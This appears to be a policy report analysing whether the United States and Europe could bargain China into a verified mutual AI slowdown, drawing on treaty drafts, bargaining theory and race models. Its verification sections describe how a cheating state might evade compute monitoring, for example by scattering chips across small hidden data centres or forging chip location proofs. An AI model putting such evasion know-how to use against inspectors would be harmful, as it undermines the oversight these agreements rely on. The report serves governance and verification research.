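# Whether the United States and Europe have enough leverage to bring a willing China into an AI slowdown

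## What a slowdown would ask of China and what counts as leverage

An AI slowdown agreement is a mutual commitment by governments to limit how fast companies and state laboratories develop the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists, but the idea gained prominent supporters in 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Most work on the most capable systems takes place in the United States and China, so most versions of the idea need Chinese participation.

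Whether the United States and the European Union could secure that participation on acceptable terms depends on their leverage, meaning their ability to change Beijing's choice by making agreement more valuable to it or refusal more damaging. This report assumes a willing China, one that would prefer some verified mutual slowdown to continued racing, though not on any terms. China's foreign ministry, however, dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think this stance may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

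If China is willing, the United States and Europe need leverage to settle the terms rather than to bring China to the table. The two sides would need to decide how much each slows, from what baseline, and whether the American lead survives the agreement. China would have to accept some foreign inspection inside buildings it regards as sensitive. Each side would also need a reason to stay in after the other has slowed down, when it would gain the most from cheating. Both will compare any package with their fallback, which is what they expect without an agreement. The terms that both prefer to their fallbacks form the bargaining range, which can be empty even when each side wants some kind of slowdown. A deal inside the range can still collapse because one side does not trust the other to keep it later, which is known as a commitment problem.

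### Three designs and their price for Beijing

Advocates of pacing have not agreed on what to measure. In the same exchange with Singer, Leicht lists model capabilities, the allocation of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. The choice matters for China because each measure would impose a different burden.

Many proposals target compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers over a long calculation, and inference is running the finished model. Developers measure training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step. The usual yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 10^15 of these steps per second.

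Amodei's design is the mildest. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training or technical progress halts. In the first step of his plan, evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. China enters in the third, when the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

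The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of that global step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the two levels in between as compulsory testing of powerful models before release, and then a mutually agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

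China would give up little at the lower levels. It already belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, and testing before release takes time but leaves a developer free to continue. China would give up more under a speed limit. Amodei outlined a domestic American version in November, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that it could require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a more advanced one. If laboratories in both countries observed the same wait, the gap between them would probably stay about the same, which would favor whichever side is ahead.

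The larger burden on China would come from the American advantages Amodei wants to keep. He writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. He also supports continued restrictions on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the outputs of a better one. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again calls for both coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". This offers Beijing little. China would accept limits on its own developers while the chip restrictions stayed in place, so the United States would use the restrictions to press China into talks but would not offer to ease them in return for an agreement.

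A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, asks for far more and also gives China more. Its authors, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability at every cognitive task until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. The treaty has three main parts:

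- **Training limits.** Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of a model that predates the treaty would have to stay below 10^23. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, so China could not train another model on that scale.
- **Chip consolidation.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, though only about a week to reach 10^22.
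- **Research limits.** Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match what once took 2.7 × 10^25. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI, and officials would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

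Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, China's leading laboratories would have to stop improving general-purpose models, and foreign inspectors would have continuing physical access to its data centres. American laboratories would face the same rules. Beijing would gain equal standing with Washington, since the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council in which each holds a veto. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. They rely on fear of extinction to bring both powers in. The draft's export controls and sanctions are for violators and countries that stay outside, and it does not explain how Washington might win over a China that is interested but unconvinced.

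The third design is the simplest. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of data-centre capacity they may add. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) It argues that recursive self-improvement needs very large additions of capacity, so even a coarse cap would cause a significant delay.

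How much China would give up under the cap depends almost entirely on the baseline. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at about 5 percent. A complete freeze would lock in an American advantage of five to one. If each side could instead add an amount equal to China's present capacity, the ratio would fall to three to one. The proposal gives no such numbers. Its stated benefits for China, more time to build up domestic demand and less dependence on exports, have no obvious connection to data centres.

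A cap on electricity also limits computing less over time, because chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the same power supply would support around four times as much computing after three years.

### What inspectors would need to see

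Verification means the processes and tools that let one party check whether another is keeping the rules. For compute limits, the first step is to find the chips. Each government would declare its stock, and inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A less intrusive method would have each chip prove its rough location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply, so this method needs hardware that resists tampering by a state.

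Continuations argues that data centres of a gigawatt or more are easy to find because satellites can see them and their heat. That holds for declared sites, but anyone cheating would build small ones. Scher and Thiergart consider a developer who splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could plausibly hide it. They expect that a state could tolerate the penalty of training across scattered sites. They would therefore track the chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the relevant kind.

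Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of all its computing work, and a verifier could re-run a sample of that work in a facility that both governments trust. The data centre passes if its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and very slow external ones, which could carry text answers to users but not the volume of data that groups must exchange in large-scale training. Engineers could also fit each chip with a secure processor that records what is in the chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

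Amodei's speed limit raises a different problem, which is verification. He models it on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile forces. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. The objection holds for outside observers, but an evaluator working inside the lab could tell the two apart, and Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any pacing commitment. A mutual speed limit would then require evaluators whom the US government trusts inside China's leading AI companies, and evaluators whom the Chinese government trusts inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

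Scher and Thiergart conclude that many agreements could be verified even at short notice, because physical access can often make up for missing technology, but that the great majority of the mechanisms they review still need years of research. For China, an early agreement would therefore mean letting inspectors walk through data centres and perhaps read code, while a later one could rely more on devices that reveal less. Waiting would also make verification harder, since there will be more chips to find and more capable AI systems may help a cheater defeat the checks.

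Some of this work can begin without a treaty. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that such tools would let both countries slow down without relying on naive trust.

### Why the United States might give up more

Limits on compute most affect whoever has the most compute. If three-quarters of the world's AI capacity is American, most of the machines that inspectors would have to watch are American too.

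Scher and Thiergart take this to its conclusion in a short scenario. An American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the system. Beijing fears that the Americans will use it to reach superintelligence soon and threatens war unless they stop. The two governments then sign what Scher and Thiergart call a "mostly one-directional agreement". China verifies that American development is moving slowly, and most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a direct share of the economic gains.

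The scenario is presented as a plausible story, not a forecast, and its date, early 2026, has passed. It is useful because it reverses the usual roles, with China making the demand and the threat and the United States restraining itself. If Beijing feared American superintelligence, it would value a slowdown for its own sake, and Washington might need to offer little else.

How lopsided a real agreement would be depends on the rule. The MIRI threshold would hold both countries to the same limit, so the United States would lose its lead and the use of its much larger stock of chips for training. A freeze on capacity would preserve the American advantage. Chinese negotiators could accept the threshold as equal treatment but reject the freeze as permanent inferiority, although both count as slowdowns.

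China might also hope that the United States slows down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which would give Beijing a reason to wait instead of signing an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that effect is strong, China would gain less by waiting than the six-month estimate implies. Neither claim is firm enough to show how long the United States could safely slow down alone.

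### Promises, threats and the three Western assets

Leverage takes the form of promises of a benefit if the other side agrees and threats of a penalty if it refuses. A government whose promise works has to deliver the benefit, while one whose threat fails has to impose the penalty or lose credibility. A threat also needs an assurance that agreeing will avert the penalty. If Beijing expects the same restrictions whether or not it signs, they give it no reason to sign.

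The West's most directly relevant bargaining asset is its own restraint. American developers are ahead, so a commitment to slow them would be valuable to a China that fears falling further behind. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would buy time to manage risks and increase US leverage in negotiations. A larger lead would make American restraint more valuable to China, but extending it would also give Beijing reason to doubt that the restraint will ever come. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but such decisions don't settle that doubt because no foreign government can hold a company to them.

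Market access is the broadest of the three. The United States and the EU can raise or lower tariffs on Chinese goods and open or close their markets to Chinese companies and investors. To use this for an AI agreement, they would have to tie concessions on market access to concessions on AI, which is called issue linkage. Market access matters especially for the EU, which has little frontier compute of its own to withhold. Using it also exposes both to retaliation, because China has counter-leverage, above all its control of critical minerals that Western manufacturers need.

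The remaining asset is chips and the tools for making them, which governments control through export controls, rules that require a company to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of these licences, presumed that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. It then began judging each application separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) places these chips just below the American frontier and notes that applicants must certify, among other things, that the exports will not materially delay orders from US customers. Washington can use the same control to promise more approvals or threaten fewer. Once it has approved a sale, it cannot offer that sale again as a reward, but it can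 threaten to stop the next one.

Chinese executives have said that the chip restrictions hurt. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on chip shipments, not money. A vice-president in Tencent's cloud business similarly complained about scarce chips in May 2025. These statements are one to two years old and come from companies that want to buy chips, and they do not show what the Chinese government would trade for better access.

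Chips give leverage because their supply chain has chokepoints, steps controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Many of those suppliers are outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch government, rather than the EU, issues its export licences. Japan supplies other essential tools and materials. South Korean firms make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and which advanced AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates the leading chips. "The West" therefore means the United States and the EU when the subject is trade or slowing their own developers, and includes Japan, South Korea and Taiwan when the subject is chips. An American president who offers Beijing easier access to chipmaking tools, or threatens to end it, is partly bargaining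 with exports that other governments license.

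## Bargaining theory and models of a race between a leader and a follower

An offer of chips or a threat of tariffs gives the West leverage only if it changes which choice Beijing prefers. A willing China can sign an agreement or refuse it, and it will sign if

*V* + *B* ≥ *F* − *p* × *T*

*V* is the value of the slowdown itself to China, including the lower risk of catastrophe and the restraint it obtains from the United States. *B* is the value of side benefits such as chips or lower tariffs. *F* is the value of China's fallback if the West adds no new penalty. *T* is the damage that a threatened penalty would do to China, and *p* is the threat's credibility, meaning how likely Beijing thinks the West is to carry it out. In words, the slowdown and the side benefits must together be worth at least as much to China as its fallback minus the penalty it expects for refusing.

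The following numbers are illustrative. China's fallback is worth 100 and the deal is worth 85, so the West has a gap of 15 to cover. Chip access is worth 10 to China, and the threatened penalty would leave it 20 worse off.

| Case | Gap | Chip access | Threat | Total | Does China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility is 0.3 | 15 | 10 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 16 | Yes |
| Chinese retaliation cuts credibility to 0.2 | 15 | 10 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 | 14 | No |
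| The United States slows more, so the deal is worth 92 | 8 | 10 | none needed | 10 | Yes |

With the deal worth 85, the threat needs a credibility of at least 0.25, so a small change in Beijing's view of Western resolve decides the outcome. China can cause that change without retaliating, because if Western governments expect to lose critical minerals after imposing a penalty, Beijing has good reason to think they won't impose it.

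The West has a matching condition. It will sign if

*W* − *G* ≥ *R* − *p* × *K*

*W* is the value of the slowdown to the West, *G* is the cost to the West of the side benefits, and *R* is the value of the West's own fallback. *K* is the cost to the West of carrying out its threat, including Chinese retaliation. A large *K* leaves the West worse off after a refusal, which should make it more willing to compromise. It also lowers *p* in China's condition.

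Suppose that the deal is worth 110 to Washington, that granting chip access lowers that value by 6, and that Washington's fallback is worth 100. Without any threat, the deal leaves Washington 4 better off than its fallback. If the United States slows more, the deal's value to China rises by 7, but the two can agree only if the extra restraint lowers the deal's value to Washington by 4 or less. This is possible because restraint also reduces a risk that both countries face, so the United States may lose less than China gains.

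### A penalty that stays whatever China does

China's condition for signing assumes that it escapes the penalty if it signs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that every threat needs this assurance. If *q* is the chance that China suffers the penalty even after it signs, the threat adds only (*p* − *q*) × *T* to the case for signing.

In the example, a threat with a credibility of 0.3 adds 6 if Beijing is certain that signing will protect it. If Beijing sees one chance in ten that the penalty will come even if it signs, the threat adds 4 and the deal fails. If the penalty is just as likely whether or not Beijing signs, the threat adds nothing, however severe it is. Making a threat harsher or more credible therefore doesn't help unless Beijing also believes the assurance that signing will protect it.

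Controls already in force are harming China now, so that harm is part of its fallback. A control that will stay whatever China does gives China no reason to agree, however damaging the control is. Amodei's plan has this weakness because it keeps the chip restrictions. The restrictions may still help indirectly by preserving the lead that makes American restraint valuable, but this raises *V* in China's condition and doesn't make refusal worse for China.

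An agreement could fix this by making the controls conditional. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which the United States and its partners could loosen their restrictions once they were able to verify China's assurances. The paper contrasts this with the controls of the time, which cut off all access to advanced chips. Washington would find it hard to make a promise to loosen them credible, because it also restricts chips to slow China's military and would still have that reason after an AI agreement.

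### Why governments miss deals that both prefer

Even when both conditions hold, governments may fail to agree. The standard explanation comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should be some settlement beforehand that gives each side at least what it expects to get from fighting. He asks what stops rational leaders from reaching it.

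*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a small model to show where that settlement lies. Two states divide a territory, and war gives all of it to the winner but destroys part of its value. If each has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the value, each expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent of the original value, from fighting. Both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent to war, so the bargaining range for one side's share runs from 40 to 60 percent, and its width equals the share of the value that war would destroy.

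An AI race resembles war in this respect if it carries a risk of catastrophe for both sides. The greater the loss leaders expect from racing, the more deals both sides would prefer to it. A government that sees little danger will see little room for a deal, whatever the actual risk.

Fearon gives two main reasons why states fail to reach such settlements. One is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent both to get better terms. Even a willing China would therefore have reason to sound reluctant. Taken alone, its foreign ministry's dismissal of Amodei's proposal could be either what Beijing believes or an opening position.

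Powell describes the resulting trade-off for the proposer. A more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the proposer with less if it is. The best offer therefore usually carries some risk of refusal. Washington could lose a deal by offering China slightly less than it would have accepted.

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. There is no authority above states to enforce their promises, so a state that would gain by breaking a deal later cannot bind itself to keep it. Powell argues that this problem underlies three kinds of conflict: preventive wars against a rising power, pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. In all three, a large and rapid shift in power can destroy an agreement that both sides would otherwise prefer to fighting.

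Disputes over sources of future bargaining power are the closest to the AI case. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever held that territory would be stronger in the next confrontation, so giving it up invited further demands. Similarly, if the United States sells China advanced chips in return for a slowdown, China will have more computing power when the two next negotiate. China faces the same difficulty if it accepts a slower pace while American companies keep their lead, because it will have less to bargain with later.

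The shift in power could also be very fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI systems which improve their own successors could give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. Such a shift would make any promise of later payment less credible. In Scher and Thiergart's scenario, China might receive a share of the economic gains from American AI, but Beijing would have to believe that the United States would still pay after becoming far stronger and no longer needing China's cooperation.

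Daniel Drezner drew a related conclusion about economic pressure in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). Rivals who expect more conflict worry that conceding now will strengthen their opponent and mark them as easy to coerce, so they resist demands that a friendly government might accept at the same economic cost. The states that governments are most eager to sanction are therefore the least willing to yield. In China's condition, this fear lowers the value of the deal because Beijing expects more demands to follow.

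### Linked issues and chokepoints

Fearon doubts that indivisible issues explain many wars, partly because states can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett set out the economic case for issue linkage in 1979. Two deals may each favor one side so heavily that the other would refuse, yet leave both sides better off when combined. If China loses 15 from a slowdown and gains 20 from tariff relief, the package leaves it 5 better off. The United States will offer the package if it values the slowdown more than the tariff revenue and protection it gives up.

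Linkage works best when the concession is worth more to China than the West loses by making it. If China gains 20 and the West loses 5, the concession can close a gap at little loss to the West. If the West loses as much as China gains, the concession only moves the loss from one side to the other. Linkage also makes the AI agreement vulnerable to other disputes. If a quarrel over car exports ends the tariff relief, China loses its reason to keep limiting AI.

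States can also link threats across issues, and the structure of trade affects how much leverage this gives them. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from those who use it or cut them off. Their theory explains why a small part of a supply chain can give a state so much leverage, but the state also needs the legal and administrative means to use that leverage. For advanced chips, several governments share those means.

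Cutting off a rival also gives it a reason to build a substitute, which lowers *T* the next time. When two governments control different hubs, each can threaten the other, so both have a reason to doubt that either will act.

### When a rival would slow down anyway

Bargaining theory treats the fallback as given. Here the fallback is a race, which economists and philosophers have modeled. The early work was pessimistic. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which each developer can cut safety to improve its chance of finishing first. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same, and safety falls among all of them.

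*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the same logic into a formula, in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure, so both race. But the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries, so the danger of racing gives neither government a direct reason to stop.

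*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds that term. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In its model, two states choose between pausing, which carries no risk of catastrophe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the value of winning, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it.

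Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, and the role of leverage differs in each. When both states fear losing control enough, pausing is rational for both, and neither needs to offer the other an incentive. When both fear falling behind more than losing control, both race, and an outside reward or penalty would have to change each state's choice. In the third situation, which lies between these two, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would too, so verification matters more than side benefits. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to close the gap.

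The lopsided case shows a weakness in the West's most relevant asset, American restraint, which is a concession only if the United States would otherwise race. If Beijing expects Washington to slow down out of fear, whatever China does, it can get that restraint without signing anything. This mirrors the problem of assurance, in which China has no reason to agree because it expects to be penalized either way.

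Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how restraint could emerge without a contract. They model two profit-seeking companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

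Two companies with equal capabilities do at least as well by advancing in step with safety as by racing forever if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × *n*

Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half the maximum speed and that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both companies race (*n*). Pacing becomes worthwhile once the effective disaster rate from racing (*λ*) reaches 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, that racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate risk, and that racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high. Faster safety progress and more patient companies also favor pacing.

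The follower's behavior matters most for China. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until the safety level or the follower catches up. The companies pause together only when they are equally advanced. An agreement that freezes the American lead would therefore require China to stop while it is behind, when the follower in this equilibrium would keep racing. The West would have to offer China side benefits in return, or let it narrow the gap before both stop.

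When companies can hide new capabilities before releasing them, a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer capabilities can stay hidden, the harder pacing is to sustain, which supports the case for evaluators who can see what companies have built but not released.

People in a laboratory version of the race behaved similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants kept making unsafe choices even when they faced substantial personal risk. Those choices depended on what others did, and participants' general appetite for risk did not explain them. An experiment with ordinary participants is weak evidence of how governments would act, but it suggests that warning Beijing about the dangers might not be enough while China is behind.

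However, China may not be racing in the sense these models assume. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they urge Washington to avoid provoking a race. If they are right, threats could persuade Beijing that it needs the technology more than it had thought, a risk that China's acceptance condition leaves out.

### An agreement whose time runs out

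Most of these models leave out how long an agreement would last and what it would cost to police. The economist Li Gan (2026) addresses both questions in *Agreements Have a Clock*, for a leader and a follower that agree to pause. He takes much of his scenario from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed a five-year US–China pause. The numbers are illustrative inputs, not estimates of what either country can do.

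Capability in the model ranges from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first to the second, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year, not counting the further speedup from better AI.

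The follower is six months behind and advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, about 10.6 percent in his main case, and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer and must increasingly rely on its own slower research. With constant research speed, the time it needs to catch up is

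ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. In Gan's full calculation, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

These 12 months are also the time the leader has to respond if both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again. That time shrinks as the pause goes on. While both comply, neither side's AI improves and the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. A secret program that begins later starts from the same capability with more compute, so its research runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it restarted after a year, and 5.7 months if it restarted after two years.

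Gan then asks whether each country would rather comply than cheat. He gives each of them four possible payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. That chance is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

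Monitoring can change this, because if inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race, so the cheater gains nothing over racing. Successful cheating gains a country 2.2 compared with racing, and cooperation gains it 1.5. A country will therefore comply if its chance of escaping detection is no more than 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent, which means inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program before it succeeds. At that detection rate, the agreement would deter a government that weighs the odds, but one that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 percent of the time.

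With a response time of 12 months, reaching 32 percent requires an average detection rate of about 0.032 findings a month. Halving the response time doubles the required rate. The countries will also refuse to spend more on monitoring than they gain from cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost, this limits the rate to about 0.056 findings a month, which is enough only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time drops below 6.9 months after the agreement has run for 18.9 months.

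The period in which cooperation is possible depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost extends the period to month 31.8, while doubling it makes agreement impossible even at the start. A two-month delay between detecting a breach and restarting development shortens the period to month 10.9. A verified commitment by both countries to the same safety research extends it to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable.

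The only drawback of monitoring that Gan counts is the resources it uses. He notes that, according to Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, arms control is also rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Chinese officials who fear that inspectors would learn military secrets would see greater drawbacks to monitoring than Gan counts.

The threat to restart must be credible too. In the main case, the country that discovers cheating prefers racing, which is worth 1.0 to it, to waiting, which is worth 0.6. But if racing is dangerous enough, it would rather let the cheater win than join in. Gan gets this result when he uses the scenario's own risks, which give a race an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. No amount of monitoring then deters cheating until safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is possible only between months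 6.1 and 10.4. Greater danger makes a slowdown more attractive to both countries but also weakens the threat that deters cheating.

### Which results depend on the assumed values

If chips accumulate while AI capability stands still, a secret program launched later will take less time to catch up. This is Gan's central mechanism, and it does not depend on the payoffs. The catch-up times depend on the assumed lag, compute growth and diffusion. No one has measured, in the sense the model requires, how much Chinese developers learn from American ones.

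The 32 percent detection requirement, the 6.9-month minimum and the 18.9-month limit all depend on how much each country is assumed to value different outcomes. Gan says that no evidence guides his figures for the value of survival and of strategic control. His result that both countries can gain from an agreement also follows from his assumption that both prefer a shared pause to a race, so it is not evidence that Beijing is willing.

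He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive. In his main case, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts with more compute and reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore not benefit the follower in this scenario if only the final winner matters, but it would if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

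How long the agreement lasts in Gan's model also depends on the assumed balance of power. Gan assumes that each country would get an equal share of control if they raced. If the leader would instead get 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the agreement lasts until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it lasts only until month 2.9. A larger American lead may therefore make Beijing more willing to bargain, as Fist and colleagues expect, but less inclined to keep an agreement. A longer lead would also give the United States more time to respond, which would help the agreement last, and Gan does not calculate the combined effect.

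The model also gives an estimate of how much China's participation in a pause would reduce the risk. If the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause reduces it to 27 percent. China's participation adds little in the first year, but it allows the pause to continue without the leader losing its lead. The chance falls to 7 percent after a joint pause of two years and to 2.3 percent after three. If the follower's program remains dangerous after the leader finishes, a joint two-year pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. On these assumptions, Washington should offer little for a short Chinese pause and much more for a long one, and how much it should offer also depends on what happens to China's program afterwards.

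### What this implies for offering China chips

Chips would make signing more attractive to Beijing but could also make the agreement harder to police. Gan tests this indirectly by making the follower's own research stronger. In every case below except the last, he also reduces diffusion so that the follower starts at the same speed. The minimum response time stays at 6.9 months.

| Follower's research capacity compared with the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
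|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | none | 6.0 months | never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | none | 4.4 months | never |

Gan finds that a follower with equal compute and the same six-month lag needs only 4.4 months to catch up, compared with 12.0 in his main case. The monitoring needed to deter the follower is inversely proportional to the time available, so this case requires about 2.7 times as much. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at Gan's assumed cost, though an agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much.

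The comparison does not isolate the effect of selling chips, because the follower with equal compute also learns nothing from the leader. Chip sales would not stop China from learning from American models. A follower that had equal compute and kept learning from the leader would catch up in less than 4.4 months.

China may already be closer to the middle of the table than to the top. In Gan's main case, the follower does only the research of its own that 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support. By the Korea Times' figures, China has about a fifth of American AI computing capacity. Under the model's square-root rule, that gives it a research capacity of about 0.45, near the case in which the agreement lasts less than three months. The comparison is rough because national totals include chips used to serve customers and the real importance of diffusion is unknown. But it suggests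 that Gan's 18.9 months is too high even before the United States offers China anything.

Smaller chip sales would shorten the catch-up time by less. In the simplified version of Gan's model, a 10 percent increase in the follower's research speed shortens it by about 0.6 months. Under the square-root rule, that increase requires about 21 percent more compute. If China's position is near the main case, the West could offer some chips and compensate with a modest increase in monitoring. If it is nearer the middle of the table, the West has little time it can give up.

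Protecting algorithms may also delay the follower more than restricting hardware does. In the main case, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. This result depends on the assumption that diffusion plays a large role in catching up. If it does, better security at American laboratories could offset some loosening of chip controls, but it would also reduce China's access to American algorithms, which Beijing might want the agreement to preserve.

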